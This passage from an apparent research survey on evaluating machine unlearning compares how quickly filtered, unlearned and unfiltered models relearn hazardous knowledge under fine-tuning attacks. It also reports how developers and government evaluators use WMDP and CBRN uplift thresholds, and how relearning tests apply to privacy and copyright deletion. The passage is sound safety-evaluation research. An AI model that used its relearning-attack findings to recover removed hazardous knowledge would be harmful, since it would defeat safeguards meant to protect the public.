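| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance. The held-out scores support a weaker conclusion, because rescaling closed only about 60% of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. With three runs per model, the size of the remaining gap is uncertain, and 293 steps is a much shorter attack than 10,000. The slowed unfiltered model matters more to evaluators. It had already learned the hazardous material and still relearned it slowly, so slow relearning alone doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge.

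A safety evaluator may also want more resistance to relearning than a filtered model offers. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They removed medical documents from the pretraining data and, every 50 training steps, ran one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed text. They measured how much medical text each model had to be fine-tuned on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

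| Model with 1 billion parameters | Medical text needed (million tokens) |
|---|---|
| Filtered | 0.10 |
| Filtered, then RMU | 0.15 |
| Filtered, with gradient ascent during pretraining | 2.09 |

A compliance benchmark would count such a large departure from the filtered model as over-unlearning, but for hazardous knowledge it is an advantage. The barrier is still modest, since 2 million tokens is about 0.01% of the pretraining text.

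### What developers and government evaluators report

Some developers use WMDP to test what a model knows rather than whether unlearning worked. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* lists WMDP's multiple-choice questions among its biological and chemical tests, along with the Virology Capabilities Test, the biology benchmarks LAB-Bench and BixBench, and open-ended questions about laboratory protocols. None of the listed tests is an unlearning metric. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) also names WMDP as a benchmark to keep in line with expert opinion on biosecurity.

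Amazon's reports focus on whether a model would materially help an attacker. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) bases its thresholds on automated benchmarks and human probing. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the model knows substantially more about weapons-related science and cybersecurity than earlier models. Amazon judged it safe to release despite this, citing red-teaming (simulated attacks by testers) and outside audits.

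In safety frameworks, the reference is usually a person without the model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the thresholds of several developers. Meta, for example, measures "uplift", the extra help a model gives, against what people can do with textbooks, the internet and existing AI. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues made a similar comparison. To test unlearning this way, researchers would have to give one group the target model and another the unlearned model, which would cost far more than running WMDP.

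*Deep Ignorance*, which staff of the UK government's AI Security Institute helped write, uses a modified form of WMDP. The paper is research on safeguards, not an assessment of a company's model before release. Nothing in these few documents suggests that forget quality or PrivLeak plays any part in decisions about releasing a model, though they can't establish what developers and governments do in general.

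### What privacy and copyright tests have borrowed

Privacy and copyright evaluators also use some tests from hazardous-knowledge work. Researchers now run relearning tests on TOFU and Harry Potter text as well as on WMDP, and Yoon, Jun and No want deletion benchmarks to include these tests, with the retrained model as the control.

Work on hazardous knowledge offers two ways to measure relearning. Lee, Foote and colleagues retrain at several learning rates and report the highest score recovered, while Glarou and Jaggi fix the score and count the training needed to reach it. Both methods would work on TOFU. For example, if an unlearned model regains the target model's score in 20 steps and a retrained model takes 200, the unlearned model has probably kept much of the knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove.

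Relearning tests can contradict tests of a model's internal activations. In Kaleem's experiment with Qwen3-0.6B, simple classifiers found no more trace of the forgotten cities after RMU than in a model that had never learned them. But after fine-tuning on half of the forgotten people, the RMU model recovered the other half's cities much better than the never-taught model did. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* uses the same definition for an invented author's details and for hazardous biology: the knowledge should be unrecoverable from both the answers and the activations. Kaleem's result suggests adding a relearning test to that definition in both cases.

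Yoon, Jun and No also want deletion benchmarks to test capabilities, as WMDP does. Suppose a company trained a model on another developer's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to remove it. After unlearning, the model might refuse every problem in that data set but still be better at mathematics for having trained on it. Their test would use new problems and compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the data. If the retrained model is worse at mathematics than the original, the unlearned model should be too.
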